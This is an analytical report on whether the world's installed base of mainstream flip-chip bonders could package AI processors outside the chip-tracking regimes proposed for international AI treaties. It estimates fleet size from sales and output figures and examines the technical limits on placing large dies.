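# Mainstream flip-chip assembly equipment as untracked capacity for packaging AI chips

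## What is flip-chip assembly, and why would a treaty on AI care about it?

Flip-chip assembly connects a finished computer chip to the small base that carries it. A semiconductor factory, or fab, makes many chips at a time on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, and a single chip cut from the wafer is called a die. A bare die is brittle, and its electrical contacts are too small and close together for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers therefore mount it on a base that spreads the contacts out, protect it, and give its heat a way to escape. The result is a package, which is what most people picture when they think of a chip. In the older method, wire bonding, the die lies face up and thin wires run from its contacts down to the base. In flip-chip assembly, the die lies face down and solder bumps on its surface connect directly to the base.

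Semiconductor Digest's *The back-end process*, a tutorial from around 2001 whose order of steps still holds, lists the advantages of flip-chip assembly as shorter signal paths, lower inductance, room for more connections on the same area of chip, and a free back surface for a heat sink. It put world output at nearly 1.5 billion flip chips a year, for everything from watches and calculators to processors with 2,000 connections. The technique has since become ordinary. Clauberg (2020), in *High-throughput, high-accuracy flip-chip bonding*, wrote that standard flip-chip bonding accounts for "the vast majority of devices in consumer products". He works for Kulicke & Soffa, which sells the machines, and wire bonding is still widely used, so he may overstate the share, but flip chips are certainly common in phones, game consoles, PCs and network equipment. Much of the assembly happens at outsourced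 semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, which package and test chips for other firms.

Several groups have drafted international agreements to restrict the training of the most powerful AI systems, usually enforced by tracking the processors. Inspectors would need to follow each AI chip from the fab to the data center, including through packaging. These groups generally assume that packaging happens at a small number of well-known sites, which is reasonably accurate for the best AI processors but very inaccurate for flip-chip assembly in general.

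### From wafer to working package

Bumping comes first, while the dies are still part of the wafer. A plating line deposits solder, or a short copper pillar capped with solder, on every contact of every die. Some large firms do this themselves and others buy it as a service. An alpha particle from an impurity in the solder can flip a bit in nearby circuits, so Amkor's data sheet *Flip Chip TS102* (2018) offers solder grades with low and ultra-low alpha emission. The distance between the centers of neighboring bumps, called the bump pitch, matters a great deal because a finer pitch leaves less room for error when the die is placed on its base.

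A wafer prober then touches fine needles to the contacts while a tester checks which dies work, so that manufacturers don't waste bases on faulty ones. A grinder thins the wafer from the back, and a dicing saw cuts it into separate dies, which sticky tape holds in place.

The base is usually an organic substrate, a layered board of resin and copper that a different supplier makes. A machine called a flip-chip bonder lifts a die off the tape, turns it over, inspects it with a camera, dips its bumps in a thin film of flux, lines it up with reference marks on the substrate and places it there. Clauberg divides the time this takes into die handling, alignment, and the process itself (picking, dipping and placing). Much of the engineering goes into doing these things at once, and the bonder he describes carries twelve nozzles on two independent heads.

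Flux is a paste that strips tarnish from metal and keeps it clean while the solder melts. It is also sticky enough to hold the die in place until soldering, according to the trade site I-Connect007. Some production lines dispense liquid flux over the whole area under the die instead of dipping the die. This method works better when the bumps vary in height and suits fast lines, but it can leave more residue to wash off.

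At this point the die is only resting on its substrate. It is joined in a reflow oven, a heated tunnel with a conveyor belt and, usually, a nitrogen atmosphere that keeps the hot metal from oxidizing. The solder melts and spreads over the pads, and the die settles by a controlled amount. Surface tension in the molten solder also pulls the die into line, which can correct a slight placement error. The process is called mass reflow because one oven melts the bumps of many dies together. The bonder only has to place the dies, so it can work quickly, which keeps the cost per die low.

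The main alternative is thermocompression bonding, in which the bonder heats a single die while pressing it onto the substrate and holds it there until the joint has set. This is more accurate and suits thin dies that would bend in an oven, but it is slower and costs more. Clauberg reports that assembly houses want more accurate mass-reflow bonders so they can put off that expense for their next generation of devices. The boundary between the two methods therefore depends partly on cost and changes over time.

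After the oven, a washing machine removes the leftover flux. A dispenser then lays liquid epoxy along one or two edges of the die, capillary action draws it into the gap underneath, and a curing oven hardens it. This underfill keeps moisture out and adds strength, but its main purpose is to protect the solder joints. Silicon and resin expand by different amounts as they warm up, and if the underfill didn't share the strain, the joints would crack after enough cycles of heating and cooling. Capillary flow is slow, so assembly lines treat many units side by side.

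The next steps depend on the product. A phone chip typically goes into a flip-chip chip-scale package (FC-CSP), which is barely larger than the die. Semiconductor Digest's *Next-generation Electronics Packaging Using Flip Chip Technology* describes an early version as a thin, light package for chips with fewer than 200 connections, but phone processors passed that number long ago. A molding press encases the chip in epoxy, which can also flow under the die and replace the underfill. A large processor goes into a flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA). A lid-attach machine spreads a heat-conducting material on the back of the die and presses a metal lid over it, though Amkor's data sheet also shows a version that leaves the die bare.

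A ball mounter then places rows of larger solder balls, which will connect the package to a circuit board, on the underside of the substrate. Another pass through a reflow oven attaches them. Small packages are made many to a strip, so a saw has to separate them. Some processors then run for hours in a burn-in oven at high temperature and raised voltage, so that weak ones fail in the factory rather than in a customer's machine. Finally, a handler loads the packages into the sockets of a tester.

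None of these steps depends on what the die computes. A bonder handles a network switch chip and an AI chip the same way, as long as their die size and bump pitch are within its limits.

### The route of a top AI processor

A leading AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so designers place several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it in the same package. The wiring between the processor and the HBM is too dense for an organic substrate. The assembler therefore first mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a finely wired layer that is often silicon, and then mounts the interposer on the organic substrate. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which follows the order of assembly.

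*谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is fighting over CoWoS?", July 2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the traffic between one processor and its memory at several terabytes a second, far more than the wide lines of an ordinary board can carry. TSMC introduced CoWoS in 2011 and now offers it in three forms. One uses a full silicon interposer, and another uses a wiring layer without the silicon. The third, now the mainstream form, sets small silicon bridges into an organic base, which costs less and warps less. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, states that conventional packaging cannot reach the density of connections that modern AI chips require. That is right for a processor built around HBM, but it doesn't settle what a designer could do without HBM.

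Few firms can do this work, because making a silicon interposer means etching holes through silicon and laying down very fine wiring, which is more like fab work than assembly. Mistakes are also expensive, because a spoiled package can waste the memory as well as the processor, and Epoch AI estimates that HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. The supply chain before and after packaging is narrow too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces an Nvidia accelerator from a TSMC die, through memory from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron and CoWoS packaging, to contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, which build the final systems.

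The group of companies doing this packaging grew slightly in 2026. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Wang, 2026, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*). In July, with Intel promoting a rival technique called EMIB, TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By November, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), orders for server CPUs were moving to ASE, its sister company SPIL, and Amkor for "CoWoS-like" packaging, because TSMC's lines were full and it gave AI accelerators priority. These are all very large companies, so an inspectorate could add them to its list without much trouble.

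Interposer packaging is also an attractive place to count AI chips, because an inspector at a CoWoS line would see mostly AI processors, while one at an advanced fab would see mostly other chips. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS supply but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers, which also go into phones, PCs and network equipment. A separate Epoch AI chart puts the four designers' share of CoWoS and HBM above 90 percent by value for 2025. The distinction still holds but has begun to blur, since 华尔街见闻 counts an Nvidia server CPU and Nvidia's network switch chips among the products that use CoWoS.

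Without an interposer, an AI processor would go through the same kind of packaging line as a console chip. This lower-grade AI packaging mounts the processor on an ordinary organic substrate, which in practice means there is no HBM beside the die. The processor would instead fetch its data from slower memory elsewhere on the board.

### What the verification proposals assume

A verification regime for AI chips tries to establish that nobody holds enough unsupervised computing power to break the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides this into three jobs: stopping forbidden work on supervised chips, steering every new chip into a supervised facility, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. If every new chip goes to a supervised facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement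 begins.

That search is the weak part of the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center processor). A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, so satellites can usually spot it. But 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling on the outside. A small flow of untracked new chips would therefore be very hard to find later, so the regime has to catch them during production.

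For production, they would track each AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, presume against any transfer outside the regime, and halt any fab that inspectors cannot track. They expect this to be enough today because only "a handful of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers, and EUV suppliers exist worldwide". (EUV is the lithography that prints the finest circuits, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines.) If tracking failed, governments could stop production. For packaging, they cite TSMC's dominance in CoWoS and see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

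That claim holds up well for accelerators with HBM, even after this year's expansion at the OSATs. But it is about CoWoS, and they draw a conclusion from it about packaging facilities in general. They limit their scope to AI accelerators and leave it to later research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could also be used in a violation. They also expect dangerous capabilities to require less computing power as algorithms improve, which would make weaker processors matter more. They add that tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips would help as that happens, though they are referring to fabs. The assumption to test is therefore that the facilities able to package an AI processor worth worrying about are few and known.

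*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes draft treaty text. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor new AI chips from fabrication onward. Packaging is among the steps to be monitored, along with HBM, logic dies, testing and assembly. Any production that can't be monitored would have to stop. The draft also controls equipment used to "fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips". It gives advanced-packaging equipment as an example and leaves the full list to an annex. Any sale of such equipment, even between two member countries, would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

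The treaty covers packaging, but how it treats ordinary packaging is unclear. Its definition does not name flip-chip bonders, reflow ovens or molding presses, and depends on how equipment is used. A bonder on a line that packages phone chips would presumably count as equipment for non-AI chips, which members may trade among themselves without restriction, until someone ran an AI processor through it. Another, broader clause would extend monitoring to facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips". If an ordinary flip-chip line can package a useful AI processor, "potentially" would cover every such line in the world, which was probably not intended.

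The chips are also loosely defined. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that monitors could recognize current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, among other factors. A processor without HBM lacks the more conspicuous of these two features. But the draft's limit on unsupervised clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, is based on total computing capacity, so 160 processors, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would reach it once they were together in a data center. It is unclear whether anyone would have noticed them at the factory.

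*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), gives packaging even less attention. It bases its case for tracking production on fabs, fewer than 20 of which make the most advanced AI chips. It mentions the work after fabrication in a parenthesis, as "further development" before the chips ship to data centers. The production measures it lists include a registry of key facilities, chain-of-custody records, tracking of materials and components, and inspections of fabs. The list doesn't mention packaging plants. The registry could include them, since Scher and Thiergart would base it on an assessment of current bottlenecks, and they leave the details of production tracking to future work. They also warn that the whole approach depends on whether alternative ways of producing chips become viable.

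Other proposals have much the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals, including these two. Six of the eight include production tracking and three include fab inspections, but the comparison has no category for inspecting packaging plants or recording packaging machines.

A bonder cannot make a die, however, so if inspectors track every AI die out of every fab, an unwatched flip-chip line has no untracked AI dies to package. Packaging matters when dies escape the controls on fabs. Someone may have stockpiled dies before the agreement, or may buy them from a fab outside it. AI dies might also leave a fab labeled as another product, which is more plausible because nearly nine-tenths of leading-edge wafers go to customers other than the four big AI designers. How much a treaty needs to control packaging depends on how much one trusts the monitoring of fabs.

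Two questions remain. Can the installed base of flip-chip equipment (every machine now in place, working or idle) package AI processors good enough to matter to an agreement? And could anyone keep track of those machines, for instance through a registry, an official record of each machine, its owner and its location that is kept up to date and open to checks?

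## How many machines are there, and who runs them?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the world's flip-chip bonders. The industry lists its sites fairly well, and some firms count other kinds of machine, but the number of flip-chip bonders has to be estimated from sales and output. That gives a few thousand machines, probably between 2,000 and 15,000, at somewhere between 100 and 250 sites. Bonders are the most useful machines to count, because the reflow ovens and molding presses used in flip-chip assembly are also used elsewhere, the ovens in circuit-board factories and the presses on wire-bonding lines.

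### The sites

The nearest thing to a census is the *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database, 2026 Edition*, a spreadsheet compiled by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and the research firm TechSearch International. It covers "back-end" facilities, which package or test chips after fabrication. The July 2026 edition lists more than 820 facilities belonging to over 300 companies (SEMI, 2026). These include more than 150 OSAT plants in China, more than 130 in Taiwan, and more than 60 in Southeast Asia. Chipmakers that package their own products, such as Intel and Texas Instruments, run many of the others, including about 45 in China and more than 50 in Southeast Asia.

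SEMI (2018) listed 320 sites, so the total has grown about two and a half times in eight years. Much of that growth comes from wider coverage. The early editions left out chipmakers' own plants, but SEMI (2022) added them and listed 475 sites. By March 2024 the list had reached 670, which SEMI (2024) divided into 500 OSAT sites and 170 chipmaker sites. Counting only OSAT sites, the list grew from 320 to 500, or 56 percent, in under six years.

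Even 56 percent is probably too high. SEMI's *Industry’s Only Worldwide OSAT Manufacturing Sites Database Now Tracks 360 Facilities* (2019) reports that more than 30 of the 40 sites added in 2019 were test facilities, and plants that only test chips don't need bonders. The same edition listed over 50 sites that put bumps on wafers, up from over 25 a year earlier. The number of bumping plants is very unlikely to have doubled in fourteen months, so many of the newly listed ones must have already existed.

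The recent additions are harder to interpret. SEMI (2025) attributed a rise to 750 sites to investment and expansion, while SEMI (2026) described the next 70 as additions to "database coverage", mostly in China and Taiwan. But the regional minimums for 2026 match those for March 2024, when the list was 150 sites shorter. SEMI may have carried over the old minimums, in which case the true figures for China and Taiwan are higher.

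SEMI's public summaries don't include a count of sites that do flip-chip assembly. The closest figure is from 2024, when more than 30 percent of sites, or a little over 200, offered at least one of several advanced techniques: flip-chip bumping and assembly, wafer-level packaging, vertical connections through the silicon, or stacked and side-by-side dies. The number would be about 250 today if that share has held. The category is too broad, since a wafer-level packaging plant may not own any flip-chip bonders.

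SEMI also counted more than 85 bumping sites in 2024, but that isn't a reliable minimum for the number of flip-chip sites. 通富微电子's *募集说明书* (2026), the share prospectus of the Chinese OSAT Tongfu Microelectronics, describes several firms that do bumping mainly for display-driver chips. The count can also miss assembly plants that buy their wafers already bumped. A range of 100 to 250 flip-chip sites allows for both problems.

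More than 170 facilities name AI and high-performance computing among their end markets. That is many more than the "handful" of packaging facilities on which Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking production. Most of the 170 probably couldn't package an AI processor, because a plant that tests memory or packages power chips for servers could name the same market. But inspectors would still have to rule them out. SEMI's database would help, since it records which sites work with organic substrates and which with silicon interposers. Anyone can buy it for $11,000, but SEMI doesn't list machine counts among the fields it advertises.

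### The owners

The ten largest OSATs had over 80 percent of the world's OSAT sales in 2024, according to figures from the Chinese research firm 芯思想 (ChipInsights) cited in Tongfu's prospectus. Four of the ten are Taiwanese (ASE, Powertech, King Yuan and ChipMOS), four are from mainland China (JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and Wise Road), and one, Amkor, is American. Taiwan's share of the market was above 30 percent, mainland China's above 25 percent and the United States' above 15 percent.

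These shares are based on where each company is headquartered, but the machines are often in other countries. Amkor is headquartered in Arizona but runs plants in mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Portugal, Singapore and Vietnam. JCET has eight production bases across China, South Korea and Singapore. A government that wanted a list of its own companies' bonders would need cooperation from several other governments.

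Tongfu, the most interesting case for AI chips, is the world's fourth-largest OSAT, with 8 percent of the market and nine production bases. It bought 85 percent of two packaging plants from AMD, one in Suzhou and one in Penang, Malaysia. 通富微电子 reports that these plants package 7- and 5-nanometer chips in FC-BGA form and can handle large CPUs, GPUs and AI chips. A Chinese company therefore already owns the kind of lines that lower-grade AI packaging would need, some of them in Malaysia. Tongfu's equipment spending also rose from 2.6 billion yuan in 2024 to 5.6 billion (about $800 million) in 2025, though this covers every kind of machine.

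Revenue is an imperfect guide to where the machines are. Small assembly houses tend to do cheaper work on older equipment, so their share of the world's bonders is probably larger than their share of industry revenue. Nearly 300 companies on SEMI's list are outside the top ten.

### The makers and what they disclose

Besi, a Dutch company, is probably the largest maker of flip-chip bonders. Its product page *Flip Chip* lists three current models for mass reflow and calls one of them "the undisputed market leader". The company's accounts make this advertising claim believable. Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of €591 million, about 80 percent of it from die attach, the industry's term for all machines that fix a die to something. Excluding spare parts and service, die-attach revenue comes to roughly $450 million. Besi also reproduces estimates by the research firm TechInsights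 that imply worldwide spending of about $750 million on die-attach machines in 2025, excluding thermocompression bonders, which would give Besi more than half the market. Its competitors in flip-chip bonders include Kulicke & Soffa, whose machine Clauberg described, ASMPT of Singapore, Shibaura and Yamaha of Japan, and some Chinese firms.

Besi's named customers include ASE, Amkor, JCET, Tongfu, Huatian, Unisem, TSMC, Intel, Texas Instruments, Infineon and Nvidia. It also publishes figures for its newest machines. Since 2021, customers have ordered more than 150 of its hybrid bonders, which join copper directly to copper without solder, and 30 of those went to a single customer in 2025. Besi expects the total market for its new type of thermocompression bonder to be 350 to 600 machines through 2030. An inspectorate could track fleets that small by serial number. Besi's flip-chip product page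 has no equivalent figure for its ordinary bonders.

Assembly companies' disclosures are no more helpful. ASE, the largest OSAT, was operating 25,001 wire bonders and 7,456 testers at the end of January 2026. It gave no figure for flip-chip bonders alongside these, even though flip-chip and related work brought in about 60 percent of its packaging revenue in 2025 and wire bonding only 33 percent. Tongfu's prospectus gives the original cost of the company's machinery, 38 billion yuan, but not the number of machines. The cost is useful for checking an estimate.

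The equipment makers know most or all of the answer, since each must know how many bonders it has shipped, but those records wouldn't show what the machines are doing now. Besi (2026) told investors in February that its flip-chip systems had gained significant share in AI work, so machines from the same product family are going to both AI and ordinary packaging lines.

### An estimate from sales

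One way to estimate the fleet is to divide yearly spending on flip-chip bonders by the price of one, then multiply by the number of years a bonder stays in service. The $750 million for die attach is a reasonable starting point. Besi put its addressable market at $1.3 billion, excluding thermocompression, and a chart shows 58 percent of this in die attach. Using 2025 spending slightly understates recent years, since Besi's revenue was 9 percent below its five-year average, but overstates the early 2010s, when the oldest machines still running were new and sales were lower. These two errors partly cancel.

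The other inputs are guesses. The $750 million also covers hybrid bonders, machines that assemble camera modules, and the many die bonders that glue dies down before wire bonding. A flip-chip share of 25 to 50 percent seems plausible. Makers seldom publish prices, so the range of $350,000 to $800,000 for a new production machine is an assumption. Besi states only that its systems have "long useful lives" and that customers can repurpose them. A service life of ten to fifteen years is a cautious reading of that, given the trade in used machines.

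| Sales route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on die attach | $750 million | $750 million | $750 million |
| Share going to flip-chip bonders | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Price of a bonder | $800,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 |
| Bonders sold each year | 230 | 600 | 1,070 |
| Years in service | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Bonders in place | 2,300 | 7,200 | 16,000 |

The estimated number of machines depends most on the assumed price. Varying the price while holding the other inputs at their middle values gives 4,500 to 10,300 machines. Varying the flip-chip share the same way gives 4,500 to 9,000, and varying the service life gives 6,000 to 9,000.

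### An estimate from output

The other way to estimate the number of bonders is to work out how many it would take to place all the flip chips made worldwide in a year. A chart in Besi's report shows world shipments of integrated circuits peaking at 8.2 billion a week, so 400 billion a year is a reasonable round number. Flip chips are a minority of these. According to SEMI's 2019 release, wire bonding was still the most common connection by number of packages, and many small chips go straight onto a circuit board without passing through a flip-chip bonder. A share of 5 to 15 percent would mean 20 to 60 billion placements a year. That share is a guess, and the estimate ignores the fact that some packages contain several flipped dies.

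Throughput is also uncertain. A bonder places small dies much faster than large ones, and it stops for new reels, new products and repairs. The worldwide average across all products is probably 2,500 to 8,000 placements an hour per machine. ASE's packaging and test lines ran at around 80 percent of capacity in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026), and 80 percent of a year is about 7,000 hours.

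| Output route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip placements a year | 20 billion | 40 billion | 60 billion |
| Placements per hour | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Hours a year | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Bonders needed | 360 | 1,140 | 3,400 |

Average throughput has the largest effect on this result. Varying it alone gives results from about 700 to 2,300, while varying the number of placements alone gives results from about 570 to 1,700.

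### Putting the two together

The middle values differ by a factor of six. Some of the gap is surely error in the guesses, but the two routes also measure different things. The output route gives the number of bonders that would be enough if every company kept its machines about as busy as ASE does and could move work freely between them. In practice, companies reserve machines for particular customers, keep old ones as spares and buy for booms that end. Besi blames part of the recent slump in equipment sales on overcapacity among Chinese assembly subcontractors, which implies that many machines there have been idle. The sales route includes idle machines, as a count of the installed base should.

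The estimate from output is therefore best treated as a lower bound, and the true number of machines probably lies between the middle of that estimate and the top of the estimate from sales. A range of 2,000 to 15,000 seems fair. If a single number is needed, 5,000 will do, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Apart from getting the makers' own shipping records, the easiest way to narrow the range would be to get better price data.

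Tongfu's accounts can be used to roughly check the figure of 5,000 bonders. If OSATs have 3,500 of them and Tongfu's share of those matches its 8 percent share of OSAT sales, it owns 280. At $500,000 each, they would have cost about 1 billion yuan, or less than 3 percent of what Tongfu has spent on machinery. That is believable for a company that also buys testers, wire bonders, saws and plating lines. If there were 15,000 bonders in the world, the same calculation would give nearly 8 percent, which looks high for one type of machine. The check uses the same assumed price, so it isn't fully independent.

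The split between OSATs and chipmakers is also uncertain. Chipmakers had a quarter of the sites on SEMI's list in 2024, but they placed between 42 and 58 percent of Besi's orders by value in each year from 2021 to 2025. Subcontractors (counted with foundries such as TSMC since 2024) placed the rest. Those orders include many machines for power chips and sensors, which mostly don't use flip-chip assembly. Chipmakers probably own between a quarter and a half of the flip-chip bonders, or 1,250 to 2,500 out of 5,000, which a scheme covering only OSATs would miss.

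For AI processors, the more important split is between lines for small FC-CSP packages and lines for large FC-BGA ones. There seems to be no public figure for this split either, and it isn't permanent, because the two kinds of line differ more in their later steps than in the bonder. The output method gives a rough estimate. PCs, consoles, graphics cards, servers, network switches and cars might together use 1 to 3 billion large flipped dies a year. TechInsights' estimate of 1.4 billion chiplets (dies designed to share a package with others) in 2024 suggests this is about the right scale. At 2,000 placements an hour, 70 to 210 busy bonders could place them. If the real fleet exceeds this minimum by the same factor as before, a little over four, there are 300 to 900 bonders on FC-BGA lines, and the other 4,000 or more place dies for phones, radio modules and other small packages.

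The FC-BGA part of the fleet is probably growing faster than the rest. Computing accounted for about half of Besi's revenue in 2025 and mobile devices for only 17 percent, although the computing share includes hybrid bonders. TechInsights expects yearly spending on assembly equipment to rise from $5.1 billion in 2025 to $8.8 billion in 2030, with die attach growing fastest, and expects the number of chiplets to reach nearly 26 billion a year. Thermocompression and hybrid bonders would place some of those chiplets. But if the forecast is roughly right, assembly companies will buy many more flip-chip bonders in the next few years, and a count made today would soon be out of date.

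## What can a mainstream flip-chip line do with a large die, and where does it stop?

Many of the bonders in that fleet could not pick up a large AI die. The scanners that print circuits on wafers expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. The biggest AI processors come close to that limit, so a bonder has to handle dies up to 33 mm long to place them.

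Besi's most advanced mass-reflow bonder can take a full-size die of 26 by 33 mm, since its product page, *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX*, lists dies from 0.3 to 40 mm on a side. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM hS* describes a faster model that stops at 14 mm, and a square die of that size has less than a quarter of the full-size area. Yamaha's YSB55w takes dies of 2 to 30 mm, according to Yamaha's *Flip Chip Bonder*, so a full-size die is 3 mm too long for it. A designer could shorten the die to 26 by 30 mm, which gives up only 9 percent of the area.

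No public figure seems to exist for how many bonders of each model are in use. But assembly houses that package small phone dies have good reason to buy the faster models, so the number of machines that could place a full-size die is probably much closer to the 300 to 900 on FC-BGA lines than to the total of about 5,000.

On accuracy, the mass-reflow machines are much alike. (A micrometer, µm, is a thousandth of a millimeter.)

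| Machine | Joining method | Placement accuracy | Top speed, dies an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi advX | Mass reflow | 4 µm (3 µm as an option) | 10,000 |
| Besi hS | Mass reflow | 4 µm | 16,000 |
| Yamaha YSB55w | Mass reflow | 5 µm | 13,000 |
| Kulicke & Soffa Katalyst | Mass reflow | Under 5 µm (under 3 µm when run slower) | 15,000 |
| Besi TC advanced | Thermocompression | 2 µm | 1,000 |

The Katalyst is the twelve-nozzle bonder from the first section, and its figures are design goals Clauberg gave in 2020. The last row comes from Besi's brochure *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, which gives the machine's speed when it dips each die in flux. All the speeds are best cases, and a line placing large dies would probably run much slower.

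Thermocompression is slow mainly because the bond head must heat up and cool down for every die. In an example from Kulicke & Soffa's *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), heating and cooling took 71 percent of each cycle. The machines also cost more, at about $1.25 million for an advanced thermocompression tool and about $450,000 for an advanced flip-chip placer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, though prices vary widely. The flip-chip price is close to the $500,000 used in the middle estimate of the fleet.

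### Placement error and bump pitch

Makers usually quote accuracy "at 3 sigma", which means that about 99.7 percent of dies land within the stated distance of their target if the errors follow a bell curve. Whether 5 µm is accurate enough depends on the size of the contacts. *Fine Pitch Flip Chip Technology*, a lecture by an IBM packaging engineer (Perfecto, 2025), lists bumps 100 µm wide at a 165 µm pitch, 30 µm wide at a 55 µm pitch, and 16 µm wide at a 40 µm pitch. The table adds two representative sizes, an 80 µm pad and a 22 µm pillar.

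| Pitch | Width of bump or pad | 5 µm error as share of width | 2 µm error as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 µm | 100 µm | 5% | 2% |
| 130 µm | 80 µm | 6% | 2.5% |
| 55 µm | 30 µm | 17% | 7% |
| 40 µm | 22 µm | 23% | 9% |
| 40 µm | 16 µm | 31% | 12.5% |

An error of 6 percent is trivial. In mass reflow, even an error of a fifth or a third of the contact's width is less serious than it looks, because the molten solder corrects much of it. Surface tension pulls each joint toward the shape with the least surface area. When a die sits off-center, all its joints lean the same way, and a leaning joint has more surface area than an upright one. Together, the joints pull the die across the liquid solder until they are upright.

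Hung, Chan and colleagues (2000) found in *Study of self-alignment of μBGA packages* that packages aligned themselves completely on a test board even when they started more than 50 percent off the pad centers. They attributed the small remaining displacement to drag from the gas flowing through the oven. Those were whole packages on relatively large solder balls, so the percentage may not apply to a bare die on copper pillars, which have much less solder to pull it into place.

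Self-alignment also fails if a bump touches the wrong pad, or two pads at once. The largest acceptable placement error in reflow is therefore closer to half the pitch than to a few percent of the pad size. By that standard, an error of 5 µm is harmless at a pitch of 130 µm and still tolerable at 40 µm.

A thermocompression bonder benefits little from this correction. Its head grips the die while the solder melts and sets, so the die stays roughly where the machine put it. Some of the extra accuracy the buyer pays for replaces the correction that happens on its own during mass reflow.

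Large dies are harder to place because the same rotation error moves their corners farther. The corner of a full-size die is 21 mm from its center. The 2015 specification in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* allows a thermocompression bonder an angular error of 0.02 degrees, which would move that corner by 7 µm. The same error would move the corner of a 10 mm square die by only 2.5 µm.

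Heat is a bigger problem than either of these errors. Perfecto gives the thermal expansion of silicon as 2.7 parts per million per degree, and that of the laminate underneath as 16. Lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, or 192 degrees above room temperature. By then, the pads under the corner of a full-size die would have moved outward, relative to the bumps, by

(16 − 2.7) × 10⁻⁶ × 192 × 21 mm ≈ 0.054 mm,

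or 54 µm, about ten times the bonder's error. This is a pessimistic figure, since large packages often use substrates with low-expansion cores, and a substrate maker can draw the pads slightly closer together to compensate. But it explains a lot. At a pitch of 130 µm, a bump 54 µm out of place is still closer to its own pad than to the next one. At 40 µm, it has gone past the next one.

Thermocompression avoids most of this movement by heating the die from above and leaving the laminate relatively cool. A silicon interposer avoids it too, because it expands at the same rate as the die.

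In lower-grade AI packaging, the substrate limits bump pitch before the bonder does. Perfecto puts the minimum pitch of an organic laminate at 90 µm. Even one of Intel's latest test packages, which has fine bumps at 55 and 36 µm, uses 110 µm for its coarsest ones, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a report from this year's Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC), the main packaging conference. Any of the mass-reflow machines above could therefore align the bumps of a processor without an interposer. A full-size die has room for about 50,000 bumps at a pitch of 130 µm. That number limits how fast data can get in and out, but the limit comes from the substrate rather than the assembly line.

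### Warpage

The same difference in expansion bends the package. During reflow, the substrate can warp away from the die, leaving some bumps without contact and squashing others into their neighbors. After the solder sets, the substrate keeps shrinking faster than the silicon and pulls the assembly into a curve. The strain can tear the fragile insulating layers on the face of the die. Engineers call these tears "white bumps" because they appear as pale spots in ultrasonic scans.

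In *Laser Assisted Bonding for Flip Chip Interconnection of Very Large Chips*, Sarr, Danovitch and colleagues from the Université de Sherbrooke and IBM's Canadian packaging plant measured the bending of a 25 by 26 mm die, about three-quarters of the area of a full-size die. It had 32,000 copper pillars at a pitch of 130 µm and sat on an organic substrate 63 mm square. The team joined six samples by mass reflow, using settings already known to work for that test chip. The dies bent by an average of 134.6 µm, with a standard deviation of 1.2 µm. Designers can at least allow for a bend this consistent. Sarr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a die 6 mm square bent by 40 µm.

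They joined four more samples with a laser, which cut the average bend to 64.5 µm. In laser-assisted bonding, a wide, even beam heats the back of the die for a few seconds, melting the solder while the substrate stays cooler. Amkor's *High Performance Flip Chip Bonding Mechanism Study with LAB* (2020) dates the company's introduction of the method to 2015 and presents it as a way to avoid the warpage of mass reflow and the low output of thermocompression. Semiconductor Engineering's *Next Gen Laser Assisted Bonding (LAB) Technology* lists all three methods as being in industrial use. An assembly house could therefore reduce warpage by keeping its bonder and replacing the oven with a laser system.

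Large dies may need such help. Perfecto advises thermocompression for large dies on substrates that warp badly, to improve yields and eliminate white bumps, and adds that a laser process can also reduce the problem. The Sherbrooke experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it couldn't test alignment on substrates with a plain metal coating instead of separate pads, and it didn't measure how many finished packages would work.

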